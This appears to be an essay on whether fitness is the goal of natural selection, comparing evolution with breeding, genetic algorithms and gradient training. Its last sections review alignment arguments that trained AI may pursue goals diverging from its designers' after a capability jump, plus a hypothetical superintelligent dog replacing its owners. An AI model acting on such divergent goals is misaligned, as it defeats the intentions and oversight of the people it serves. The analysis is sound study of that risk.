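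Darwin's theory didn't need the concept of fitness. According to *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* (Kimbrough, 1980), the theory's core is that if organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, not all organisms can reproduce, and some traits help their owners survive and breed, then the group will change over time. Darwin later accepted Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" as another name for this process. Modern versions of the theory can also do without fitness, by defining selection as some genes reproducing more than others for reasons other than chance. Kimbrough concludes that fitness measures how strong selection is, much as miles per hour measure a car's speed without moving the car.

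Fitness could still exist in nature. Many philosophers take it to be an organism's ability to survive and reproduce. A cell can have that ability even if nobody measures it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it.

### Fisher's theorem

The flask is also the best case for saying that selection has an objective. When the two types are equally common, mean fitness is 1.05. A day later, the fitter type makes up 52.4% of the cells, and mean fitness is 1.0524. This rise equals the variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean. Each type is 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025, and dividing by 1.05 gives about 0.0024. A variance can't be negative, so selection never lowers mean fitness in a population like this. The mean keeps rising towards 1.1 as the fitter type takes over.

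In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a result of this kind that also covers sexual reproduction, and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) defends a modern reading of it, on which the part of the change in mean fitness due to selection equals the *additive genetic variance* in fitness (divided by mean fitness, if we count in generations). To calculate this variance, we pretend that each copy of a gene adds a fixed amount to fitness whatever other genes are present, and choose the amount that fits best.

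In one of Grafen's examples, organisms carry zero, one or two copies of a useful gene. Their fitnesses are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and they make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the population. The best-fitting amount is 0.143 per copy. Selection raises the average number of copies from 0.80 to 0.88, so its contribution to mean fitness is 0.08 × 0.143, or about 0.0114. But the total change also depends on how the organisms mate:

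| Mating | Change from gene frequencies | Change from gene combinations | Total change in mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.0114 | −0.0041 | +0.0074 |
| Each organism fertilises itself | +0.0114 | +0.0106 | +0.0220 |

When organisms with one copy self-fertilise, some of their offspring have zero copies and an equal number have two. The average fitness of these offspring is 1.05, compared with 1.0 for organisms with one copy. Random mating lowers average fitness here because it produces more organisms with one copy.

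Grafen argues that only the gene-frequency column is due to selection. If the three fitness numbers were heights instead, and every organism left the same number of offspring, there would be no selection, but self-fertilisation would still raise the average height by 0.01 in the first generation. The same reshuffling happens when the numbers are fitnesses, and it seems right not to credit selection with a change that would occur without it.

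### When selection lowers mean fitness

Selection can also change the fitnesses themselves. Suppose 90% of a population are cooperators, who give up one offspring each to help everybody, and the rest are defectors, who accept the help and give up nothing. Everyone starts with a fitness of 2 and gains 3 times the proportion of cooperators. Cooperators therefore have a fitness of 2 + 2.7 − 1 = 3.7, and defectors have 4.7. The defectors leave more offspring, so a generation later there are fewer cooperators and less help for everyone:

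| | Share of cooperators | Fitness of cooperators | Fitness of defectors | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 90% | 3.70 | 4.70 | 3.80 |
| After, if fitnesses had stayed the same | 87.6% | 3.70 | 4.70 | 3.82 |
| After, with the actual fitnesses | 87.6% | 3.63 | 4.63 | 3.75 |

Fisher's theorem describes the step from the first row to the second. Mean fitness rises by 0.024, which is the variance (0.09) divided by the mean (3.80). The loss of help then lowers everyone's fitness by 0.071, so mean fitness falls by 0.047 overall. It keeps falling until almost everyone defects and the mean is close to 2, half the mean in a population of cooperators.

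Grafen doesn't count changes like the 0.071 as part of selection. Selection acts only on the differences that exist at the moment, not on how the fitnesses change afterwards. Grafen also considers populations of fixed size. If we measure fitness relative to the average, mean fitness in such a population is always 1, yet useful genes spread exactly as before. In the random-mating example, selection still contributes 0.0114 in the first generation, and the other changes cancel it out.

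The opposing view is that the whole fall in fitness is an effect of selection, because selection made the cooperators rarer, which made everyone less fit. Birch makes this objection in general terms in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. As a repair, Okasha has proposed that the theorem gives the change due to selection in a constant environment, where a gene's environment includes the other genes around it. Birch replies that this claim is empty for populations where selection can't act without changing that environment.

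We can accept Grafen's arithmetic, which identifies something selection always does, and still agree with Birch that it doesn't establish where the population will end up. Someone climbing a dune of loose sand goes uphill with every step, but each step also brings sand down, so they can end up lower than they started. This gap in Grafen's result is serious if we want to know whether high fitness is selection's goal.

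### Four claims about maximisation

People who say that selection maximises fitness can mean different things. Birch separates four claims, each of which has trouble with some cases:

| Claim | What it asserts | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | A population of defectors |
| MAX-B | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness | Defectors replacing cooperators |
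| MAX-C | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that maximise its own fitness | Sickle-cell anaemia |
| MAX-D | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards the state where every organism has those traits | Contests like rock-paper-scissors, in which types keep replacing one another in a cycle |

MAX-A and MAX-B hold in some simple models, where only one gene matters, mating is random, organisms differ only in survival, and fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. With more genes, a gene that helped a parent can harm the offspring, who inherit it in a new combination. Birch cites a two-gene model from 1964 in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak.

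MAX-C fits the case of the defectors better. An organism has one more offspring by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do. So every defector maximises its own fitness, even though the population's mean fitness is as low as it can be.

Sickle-cell anaemia is a harder case for MAX-C. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two have a serious blood disease. Suppose, for illustration, that fitness is 0.8 with no copies, 1 with one and 0 with two. Under random mating, the sickle-cell version settles at a sixth of all copies of the gene. About 28% of babies then have one sickle-cell copy, the fittest combination, and about 3% have two and therefore the disease. Mean fitness is 0.83, the highest that random mating allows, so this example supports MAX-A but counts against MAX-C.

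In earlier work known as Formal Darwinism, Grafen tried to connect changes in gene frequencies with the idea of an organism choosing the best available strategy. The proofs use two technical terms. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some inherited characteristic, real or hypothetical, would change between generations. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some feasible trait. Grafen proved four links:

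- If every organism has the best feasible traits, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best feasible traits.

Birch accepts the proofs but points out that having neither scope nor potential is not the same as being at a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is stable, yet its members differ in fitness, so there is still scope for selection. In a population where everyone has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, everyone has the best feasible trait, so there is neither scope nor potential. But a quarter of their children would have no copies and a quarter would have two, so mean fitness would fall from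 1 to 0.70 in one generation.

So the links don't support MAX-C. Birch thinks that at most they support a weaker claim, MAX-C**, which says that a population has neither scope nor potential for selection if and only if every organism has the best feasible traits. Even this assumes no mutation and that neither version of a gene has an unfair advantage in getting into the next generation. The links don't support MAX-D either, because they also hold for a population that keeps cycling through the same states.

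MAX-C may still be approximately right in the long run. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium could be a temporary stop, since a mutation might one day protect people against malaria without causing the disease. We can't determine from theory alone whether such a mutation will appear before the environment changes. Birch therefore suggests working out the conditions under which selection maximises fitness, then investigating whether they held when particular traits evolved. In his 2018 paper, Grafen also sets maximisation aside and defends only the claim that selection improves fitness.

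### Which fitness?

These claims also depend on what we mean by fitness. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin have argued that no single notion of fitness can account for how every kind of population changes. The number of offspring is the obvious choice, but it can predict the wrong winner when types breed at different ages. Suppose each organism breeds once and then dies:

| | Breeds at age one | Breeds at age two |
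|---|---|---|
| Growing population: offspring per organism | 2 | 3 |
| Descendants after two years | 4 | 3 |
| Shrinking population: offspring per organism | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Descendants after two years | 0.64 | 0.7 |

In both populations, the type with fewer offspring becomes more common. Averaging over good and bad years can also mislead us. A type that leaves 2 offspring every year has 4 descendants after two years, while one that alternates between 1 and 3.5 has only 3.5, despite its higher average of 2.25 per year.

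Grafen thinks Fisher solved the problem of age. Each age group has a *reproductive value*, which measures how much its members are expected to contribute to future generations. An organism's fitness at a given moment is the proportion by which its expected contribution differs from the value for its age. Suppose a newborn has a reproductive value of 1 and an adult has a value of 2. If a particular adult has a 60% chance of surviving the year and is expected to have one offspring, its contribution is 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2. That is 10% more than 2, so its fitness is 0.1.

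This gives biologists one method for many populations, but it doesn't always pick out the same feature of an organism. Breeding early is an advantage in the growing population above and a disadvantage in the shrinking one. So to specify what selection aims at, we have to describe the population as well as say that the aim is fitness.

Grafen also treats a definition of fitness as correct partly because Fisher's theorem holds when we use it. That is a reasonable way to find out what selection improves, and the answer isn't trivial, since there might have been no such quantity. But if we chose the measure because selection raises it, its rise is weak evidence of a goal, just as the behavior of Dennett's lectern was weak evidence for desires chosen to fit that behavior.

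### Does selection work on fitness or on traits?

Philosophers also disagree about whether the definition of selection should mention fitness. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* compares two kinds of definition. Fitness-centred definitions require differences in organisms' overall ability to survive and reproduce, while trait-centred definitions require only that differences in some trait cause differences in reproductive success.

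The philosopher Elliott Sober described a case in which the definitions disagree. One type of organism is more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators. Suppose 60% of the first type survive disease and 90% of those survive predators, while 90% of the second type survive disease and 60% of those survive predators. Then 54% of each type survive, and if they are equally fertile, they have the same fitness. A fitness-centred definition implies that there is no selection here, but disease is killing more of one type, predators are killing more of the other, and the two effects cancel out.

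Marshall Abrams has proposed a definition of selection that could cover this case. Under his definition, selection also occurs when types stay equally common because they are equally fit. Jeler objects that any trait with no effect on reproduction would then be under selection, which seems unacceptable.

A trait's effects can also cancel each other out. Male water boatmen, which are aquatic insects, have a claw-like segment on their front legs. In a laboratory study that Jeler discusses, females preferred males with large segments, but large segments were a disadvantage when males competed with each other. If these effects balanced exactly, changing the segment's size would not change overall mating success. Jeler therefore requires only that the trait be a *contributing cause*, meaning that it would make a difference by one route if we held the other routes fixed.

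Jeler's argument seems strong as a point about how to define selection. Disease, predators and choosy mates respond to particular traits, and fitness is the sum of the effects. Biologists still need that total to predict which types will spread, as Jeler acknowledges. But the argument doesn't rule out fitness as a goal, because a process that aimed at fitness also wouldn't favour either of two equally fit types.

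### Raising fitness and aiming at it

If a goal has to be represented, fitness isn't the goal of natural selection, because no part of the process represents it. If the goal is whatever best describes where a process goes, the answer depends on the population. High mean fitness is a good description of where the bacteria are heading, but a bad one of where the cooperators and defectors are.

Testing whether a population recovers from a disturbance gives a similar result. Killing most of the fitter bacteria lowers mean fitness, and selection then raises it again. Adding cooperators to a population of defectors raises mean fitness, and selection then lowers it back towards 2, so by this test alone the second population's target is low mean fitness.

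A better description of both populations is that each organism ends up with the traits best for its own fitness, given what the others are doing. Even this fails for sickle-cell anaemia, at least until a suitable mutation appears. It also describes organisms rather than selection. Biologists who study behaviour often treat an animal as if it were a rational agent trying to maximise its fitness, and ask which strategy it would choose. Birch calls this "agential thinking", and it doesn't require the animal to reason or to know anything about fitness.

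Okasha distinguishes this kind of agential thinking from the kind that treats natural selection itself as the agent, often called Mother Nature. The distinction matters in the case of the defectors. Each defector behaves as if it wanted as many offspring as possible, and defecting is the right choice given that goal. But an agent that wanted a population of fit organisms would have kept the cooperators, who would have had twice as many offspring.

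## Training compared with evolution, breeding and genetic algorithms

Programmers write the loss used to train a neural network, while bacteria evolve without anyone writing a fitness function. Processes such as breeding and genetic algorithms fall between these cases, because a person or a program does some of the selecting. A few of them measure success more directly than ordinary training does, because they try out candidates and score each one.

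### From no score to a computed score

Around 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer. He wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, released it into a block of memory, and introduced random errors into the copies. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though errors while running moved a program closer to deletion. Shorter programs soon evolved, including parasites of about 45 instructions that could copy themselves only by running a neighbouring program's copying code.

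Nothing in Tierra's code selects programs by a fitness score. We can confirm this by reading all of the code, whereas we can't inspect every cause at work in a flask of bacteria. The reaper has an explicit rule about mistakes, but that rule isn't a hidden measure of fitness, because a program that never made a mistake and never copied itself would still die out.

In breeding, somebody does apply a criterion. Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* describes a breeder who wants light-coloured moths. One gene has a light version and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. Judging by eye, the breeder picks all 36 of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. This raises the light version's share of the gene pool from 60% to 67.5%.

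If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5. The breeder looks only at colour and never calculates these numbers. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say the breeder was optimizing for fitness, because fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favoured each version.

Breeding also has side effects that resemble implicit biases. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. People presumably measured neither trait when choosing which dogs to keep.

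A *genetic algorithm* does the breeder's job in software. Take the two-parameter problem, where the model predicts *a* + 2*b* and the answer is 1, and suppose the program starts with four candidates:

| Candidate (*a*, *b*) | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |

The program keeps the best two and combines them, taking *a* from one and *b* from the other. One of the offspring is (0.5, 0.3), which predicts 1.1 and has a loss of 0.005. The program would also make small random changes before scoring the next generation. It computes every loss but uses only their ranking, so adding 5 to each loss or squaring each one would leave the same two candidates ranked highest.

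An *evolution strategy* keeps one set of parameters and makes many slightly altered copies of it. It scores every copy, then moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. The changes are normally random, but this example uses four chosen ones to keep the arithmetic short. From (0, 0), raising *a* by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.405 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.605. For *b*, the losses are 0.32 and 0.72. Dividing each difference in loss by 0.2, the distance between the two copies, gives slopes of −1 and −2, which is exactly the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program moves to (0.1, 0.2), as gradient descent does.

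In 2025, researchers reported that evolution strategies could fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, and that the results differed from those of gradient-based methods. One reason to expect differences is that an evolution strategy has its own implicit bias. It reduces the average loss of altered copies of the model, so it tends to avoid steep regions of the loss, where many of the copies do badly.

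We can calculate this bias for the valley whose loss is *sx*²/2 + (*s* − 11)²/2, with its lowest point at *s* = 11. If the random changes to *x* and *s* have a standard deviation of 1, the average loss of the copies is the loss at the centre plus (*s* + 1)/2. That average is lowest at *s* = 10.5, so the program settles near there, where the valley is a little flatter, even though the code has no term for flatness.

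### What the three positions make of these cases

The table sets out the two views on which a process can have a goal:

| Process | What it computes | If a goal must be represented | If the goal is the best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No score | No goal | Depends on the population |
| Tierra | A queue for deletion, but no score | No goal of fitness | Depends on which programs are present |
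| Breeding | The breeder's judgement of a trait | The trait, if the breeder is part of the process | The trait, and perhaps what changes with it |
| Genetic algorithm | A score for each candidate | A good score | A good score, plus any bias |
| Evolution strategy | A score for each altered copy | A good score | A good score in a fairly flat place |
| Gradient training | Slopes, and usually a score that the update ignores | A low loss, if slopes can represent it | A low loss, plus any compact bias |

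The bottom half of the table is a problem for the view that a process must compute the thing it aims at. An evolution strategy evaluates the loss but not its slopes, while a gradient program with hand-written slopes evaluates only the slopes. Both can make the same move from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), so it would be strange if only one of them had a goal. Defenders of the stated loss can avoid this result by counting the slopes as a representation of the loss, but then they can't also argue that a process needs to check its score to have a goal.

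On the no-goal view, the breeder wants light moths and the programmer wants a good score, but the processes they set up have no goals. A process can serve someone's purpose even without a criterion, since Ray could run Tierra to study evolution without preferring any particular program.

Breeding is a harder case for the no-goal view because the breeder, who has a goal, takes part in every round. Suppose the breeder installs a camera that measures each moth's brightness and opens a gate for the light ones. If the camera makes the same choices as the breeder, the population changes in the same way. Someone who holds the no-goal view would say that the goal still belongs to the breeder, even when the breeder is away. Someone who thinks a goal requires only a represented criterion would say that the camera and gate now have a goal. This is the same disagreement as the one about training, so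 involving a person in the selection doesn't resolve it.

### Is evolution an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, yet they call evolution a "base optimizer", their term for a process that produces another optimizer. Here, the optimizer produced is the human brain. They write that evolution, to a first approximation, selects organisms by their *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts both an organism's own reproduction and the help it gives to others who carry the same genes.

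Natural selection doesn't qualify under their own definition, because its objective isn't stored anywhere. They still contrast that objective with the one "stored in the human brain". They call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof in a footnote. That is a fair warning, but it leaves open which part of the definition to give up.

One option is to drop the requirement that base optimizers represent their objectives explicitly, but it would then be hard to count fitness as a base objective without also counting implicit biases. The base objective would still be the criterion that a process "uses" to select, in a sense of "uses" loose enough to include natural selection. In that sense, gradient descent from (0, 0) also "uses" smallness to select among perfect fits.

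The other option is to keep the requirement and say that evolution produced optimizers but was not one itself. Human brains would still be proof that a process can produce goal-directed minds without aiming to, but they would no longer be an example of two objectives diverging, because evolution would not have had an objective.

### Is fitness more like a loss or a regularizer?

Fitness is like an implicit regularizer in that researchers have to work out what it is by studying what a process does. Both also change with the circumstances. Fitness depends on whether the population is growing, for example, and an implicit regularizer depends on the learning rate.

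But an implicit regularizer only adjusts a movement that the loss drives, whereas fitness differences summarise the whole effect of selection. If all the bacteria in a flask are equally fit, selection stops changing the mixture, just as gradient descent stops when the loss is flat. In this respect, fitness resembles a modified loss with no stated part.

Natural selection has no stated loss, so what counts as a bias depends on how we define fitness. Suppose one type of cell has 2 offspring on average, but harmful mutations kill 40% of them. Another type has 1.8 offspring and loses only 10%. The second type spreads because it leaves 1.62 survivors per cell instead of 1.2. A biologist who measures fitness by births will say that selection is biased towards types that tolerate mutations, while one who counts survivors will say that the fitter type won. An evolution strategy has a similar bias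 towards flat regions of the loss, but its code contains a stated loss that we can compare with the result.

Representing a quantity and using it isn't enough to make a high value of that quantity a program's goal. The program also has to use the quantity to choose between alternatives, as a genetic algorithm does when it keeps the better candidates. A biologist could simulate two types of bacteria by multiplying their numbers by 1.0 and 1.1 each day. The program would represent both fitnesses and use them at every step, and its population would match the one in the flask. But it wouldn't be choosing the fitter type, and it would multiply by 0.9 in the same way.

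### From human evolution to AI

Some researchers use evolution as evidence about what goals trained AI systems will have. They argue that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness but humans don't pursue it, so an AI trained on some objective may not pursue that objective either. Although the conclusion is about the goals of trained systems, the argument starts from a claim about the goal of evolution, the process that produced humans.

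In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss doesn't make an AI represent that loss internally and pursue it in new situations. His evidence is that evolution optimized humans under "a very exact, very simple loss function", yet they don't explicitly pursue it. He calls human evolution the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence.

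Yudkowsky also claims that farming didn't immediately break the match between human behaviour and reproductive fitness, and that the match broke much later, when people quickly acquired a great deal of technology, including contraception. He expects AI systems to go wrong in a similar way, with many safeguards failing together after a rapid gain in ability.

His explanation is that false beliefs lead to bad predictions about the world, so training can correct them. But if a goal fits every training case and differs from the intended goal elsewhere, training doesn't reveal the difference. He concludes that abilities will carry over to new situations better than *alignment*, the match between what a system pursues and what its designers intended.

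Soares tells a similar story about apes in *A central AI alignment problem*. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have worked out how either affected their genetic fitness. Humans can work it out, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares predicts that AI systems will go through a comparable "sharp left turn", in which they become much more capable and their earlier good behaviour no longer predicts how they will act. He argues that many kinds of training push a system towards thinking accurately, but nothing pushes it as strongly towards the particular goal its designers chose.

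Soares defends the claim about humans in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Few people would agree to have their enjoyment of beautiful scenery replaced with calculations that served their reproduction better. Many parents would still love their children if the children somehow no longer had genes. These examples are convincing about what humans value, but they don't show that fitness was the objective of evolution.

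### Selected for what?

Sotala argues that evolution selects for particular traits, such as dark wings or care for offspring, rather than for fitness, and that the traits it favours keep changing. In this view, fitness measures how strongly evolution favours those traits at the time. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths were better camouflaged and became more common. When the air got cleaner, light moths took over again. Fitness rose in both periods, but through opposite changes in colour.

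Sotala's clearest case is a kind of bacterium that can make a toxin together with an antidote. Both take energy to produce. The numbers here are only illustrative, and give the offspring per cell of each type when one type makes up most of the population:

| Most cells make | Toxin and antidote | Antidote only | Neither | Which type spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Toxin and antidote |
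| Toxin and antidote | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Antidote only |
| Antidote only | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Neither |

When most cells are defenceless, making the toxin is an advantage because it kills competitors. Once nearly every cell has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so cells that make only the antidote take over. With the toxin gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, so the population becomes defenceless again and the cycle restarts. Whether selection favours the toxin therefore depends on how common the antidote is.

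Someone training a picture classifier doesn't reverse the criterion like this, so Sotala infers that a trained AI should be more likely than an evolved animal to do what the process selected it for. Even the human case gives some reason for optimism, because selection favoured people who cared about their offspring, and most people still do.

Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past. Foragers have long limited family size, sometimes by infanticide. In one field study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. On this view, evolution gave people several desires and a way of weighing them according to circumstances, and modern people who choose to have few children are still weighing them that way.

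The first commenter to reply accepted most of Sotala's facts about evolution but not the conclusion. Selection in the wild favours light moths when they survive and reproduce better, and dark moths when they do. The commenter argued that survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to the real target than a changing list of colours. The commenter agreed that a breeder's target is colour, because the breeder starts with a preferred colour and sets the moths' chances of surviving and reproducing to suit it, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour is favoured.

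This is a good reply to the moth example. "Whatever reproduces best here" is shorter than a history of favoured colours, and it also predicts what will happen if the soot returns. But part of its success is automatic, because we filled in the bacteria table so that the type with the most offspring spreads in every row. To predict which type will spread, we have to find out how the toxin works and which types are immune to it.

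The commenter also compared evolution to reinforcement learning with several competing players. Early in training, a program that plays the board game Go might earn rewards for a tactic that works against weak opponents, then stop earning them once its opponents learn to counter it. The favoured tactic changes, but we still say the program is being trained to win.

Sotala answered that the reward for winning stays the same throughout, and that the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded first for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. The comparison with losing seems too strong, since a toxin is closer to a tactic than to a victory. But the cases do differ, because the rules of Go determine who won a game even if that game has no effect on training, while success in reproduction has no definition apart from reproduction itself.

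### Which versions need a single objective?

The commenter didn't think the argument depended on whether the process that instils drives has one goal, many goals or none. Humans have drives that led to surviving children in the past but lead to fewer children in modern conditions. An AI could similarly acquire drives that produce good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

Broad drives are especially likely to have new results, because a mind has to reason about how to satisfy them. For most of history, nobody could try to eradicate a disease. Once people had vaccines and international organisations, curiosity, altruism and the fear of death were enough to lead them to eradicate smallpox, without any new drive.

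Sotala agreed with the argument in this form and distinguished it from a stronger one. The weak argument is that we have no particular reason to expect good behaviour to continue when conditions change. The strong argument is that we have good reason to expect behaviour so different that we would hardly recognise the original goal in it. Sotala thinks the strong argument does need evolution to have optimized consistently for one thing. If it didn't, humans may have mixed motives simply because evolution selected for a mixture.

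We can sort the claims made so far in the same way:

| Claim | Does it need one fixed objective? |
|---|---|
| Selection by some criterion can produce minds that don't want to satisfy it | No |
| Drives can last while their results change | No |
| An exact, simple loss doesn't produce a mind that pursues it | Yes, if humans are the evidence |
| Humans kept to evolution's objective for a long time and then abandoned it | Yes, because otherwise there was nothing to abandon |
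| Abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do | Not for the explanation, but yes for the evidence from humans |

The claims marked "yes" require the criterion to stay fixed, but nothing has to compute it. If selection had favoured the same trait for a million years, humans would be useful evidence even though nothing calculated a score. They would be better evidence than a loss that engineers kept rewriting, even if a computer evaluated that loss at every step. Whether the criterion stays fixed therefore matters more here than whether the process represents it, which is the difference that has taken up most of the debate about goals.

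AI training doesn't always have a fixed criterion either. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then reward it for other things, such as correct answers and helpful replies. If a model has mixed motives, this mix of training criteria might be the reason. Sotala explains mixed motives in humans in a similar way.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares concedes that natural selection isn't really an optimizer and can't want anything. He says this doesn't help, because an AI might likewise find its makers too incoherent to have had clear goals, and it wouldn't care about those goals anyway. That seems right as a reply to anyone who hopes a system will respect the intentions behind it. But it doesn't restore the strong argument, because it assumes that the AI's goals have already diverged from ours.

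### What evolution acts on

Other critics say that evolution is weak evidence even if it had a fixed objective. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution selects genomes, while training adjusts the network itself. A genome would have to specify a body whose brain, after years of growing and learning, wanted something as abstract as genetic fitness in almost any surroundings. That may be impossible. The equivalent in AI would be to choose only a network's design and training settings and hope that it came to pursue the right goal.

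Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that animals go through billions of steps of learning during their lives, and nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly shift the balance of inherited traits in the next generation. In gradient training, the parameters carry what the model has learned from one update to the next.

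It is also unclear what evolution's supposed objective would be. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution favours the spread of inherited traits, not of DNA molecules. A cell could easily carry extra copies of its DNA, but this wouldn't count as success unless it produced more organisms with the same traits. On this view, parents who want children like themselves are closer to evolution's "objective" than Soares's example of children without genes suggests.

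In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist Doomimir responds to objections like these by conceding that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but he says the differences don't affect the lessons he draws. He is right about the lesson that a process can produce a mind that doesn't value the criterion used to shape it. But the differences do matter to how likely this is in AI training, because they affect how precisely the process can shape a mind.

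*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by comparing training with dog breeding instead of evolution. Breeders and AI developers both choose what to select for and control the environment. The results with dogs are fairly reassuring, since many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should also be more precise than breeding, which has to wait for useful variations to appear.

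But according to the same essay, a superintelligent dog might not be safe. It might decide that humans were mediocre owners and replace them with better ones. This worry arises because several different desires could have made a puppy friendly. It doesn't depend on treating fitness as evolution's goal, since a breeder who picks the friendliest puppies applies an explicit criterion in every generation.
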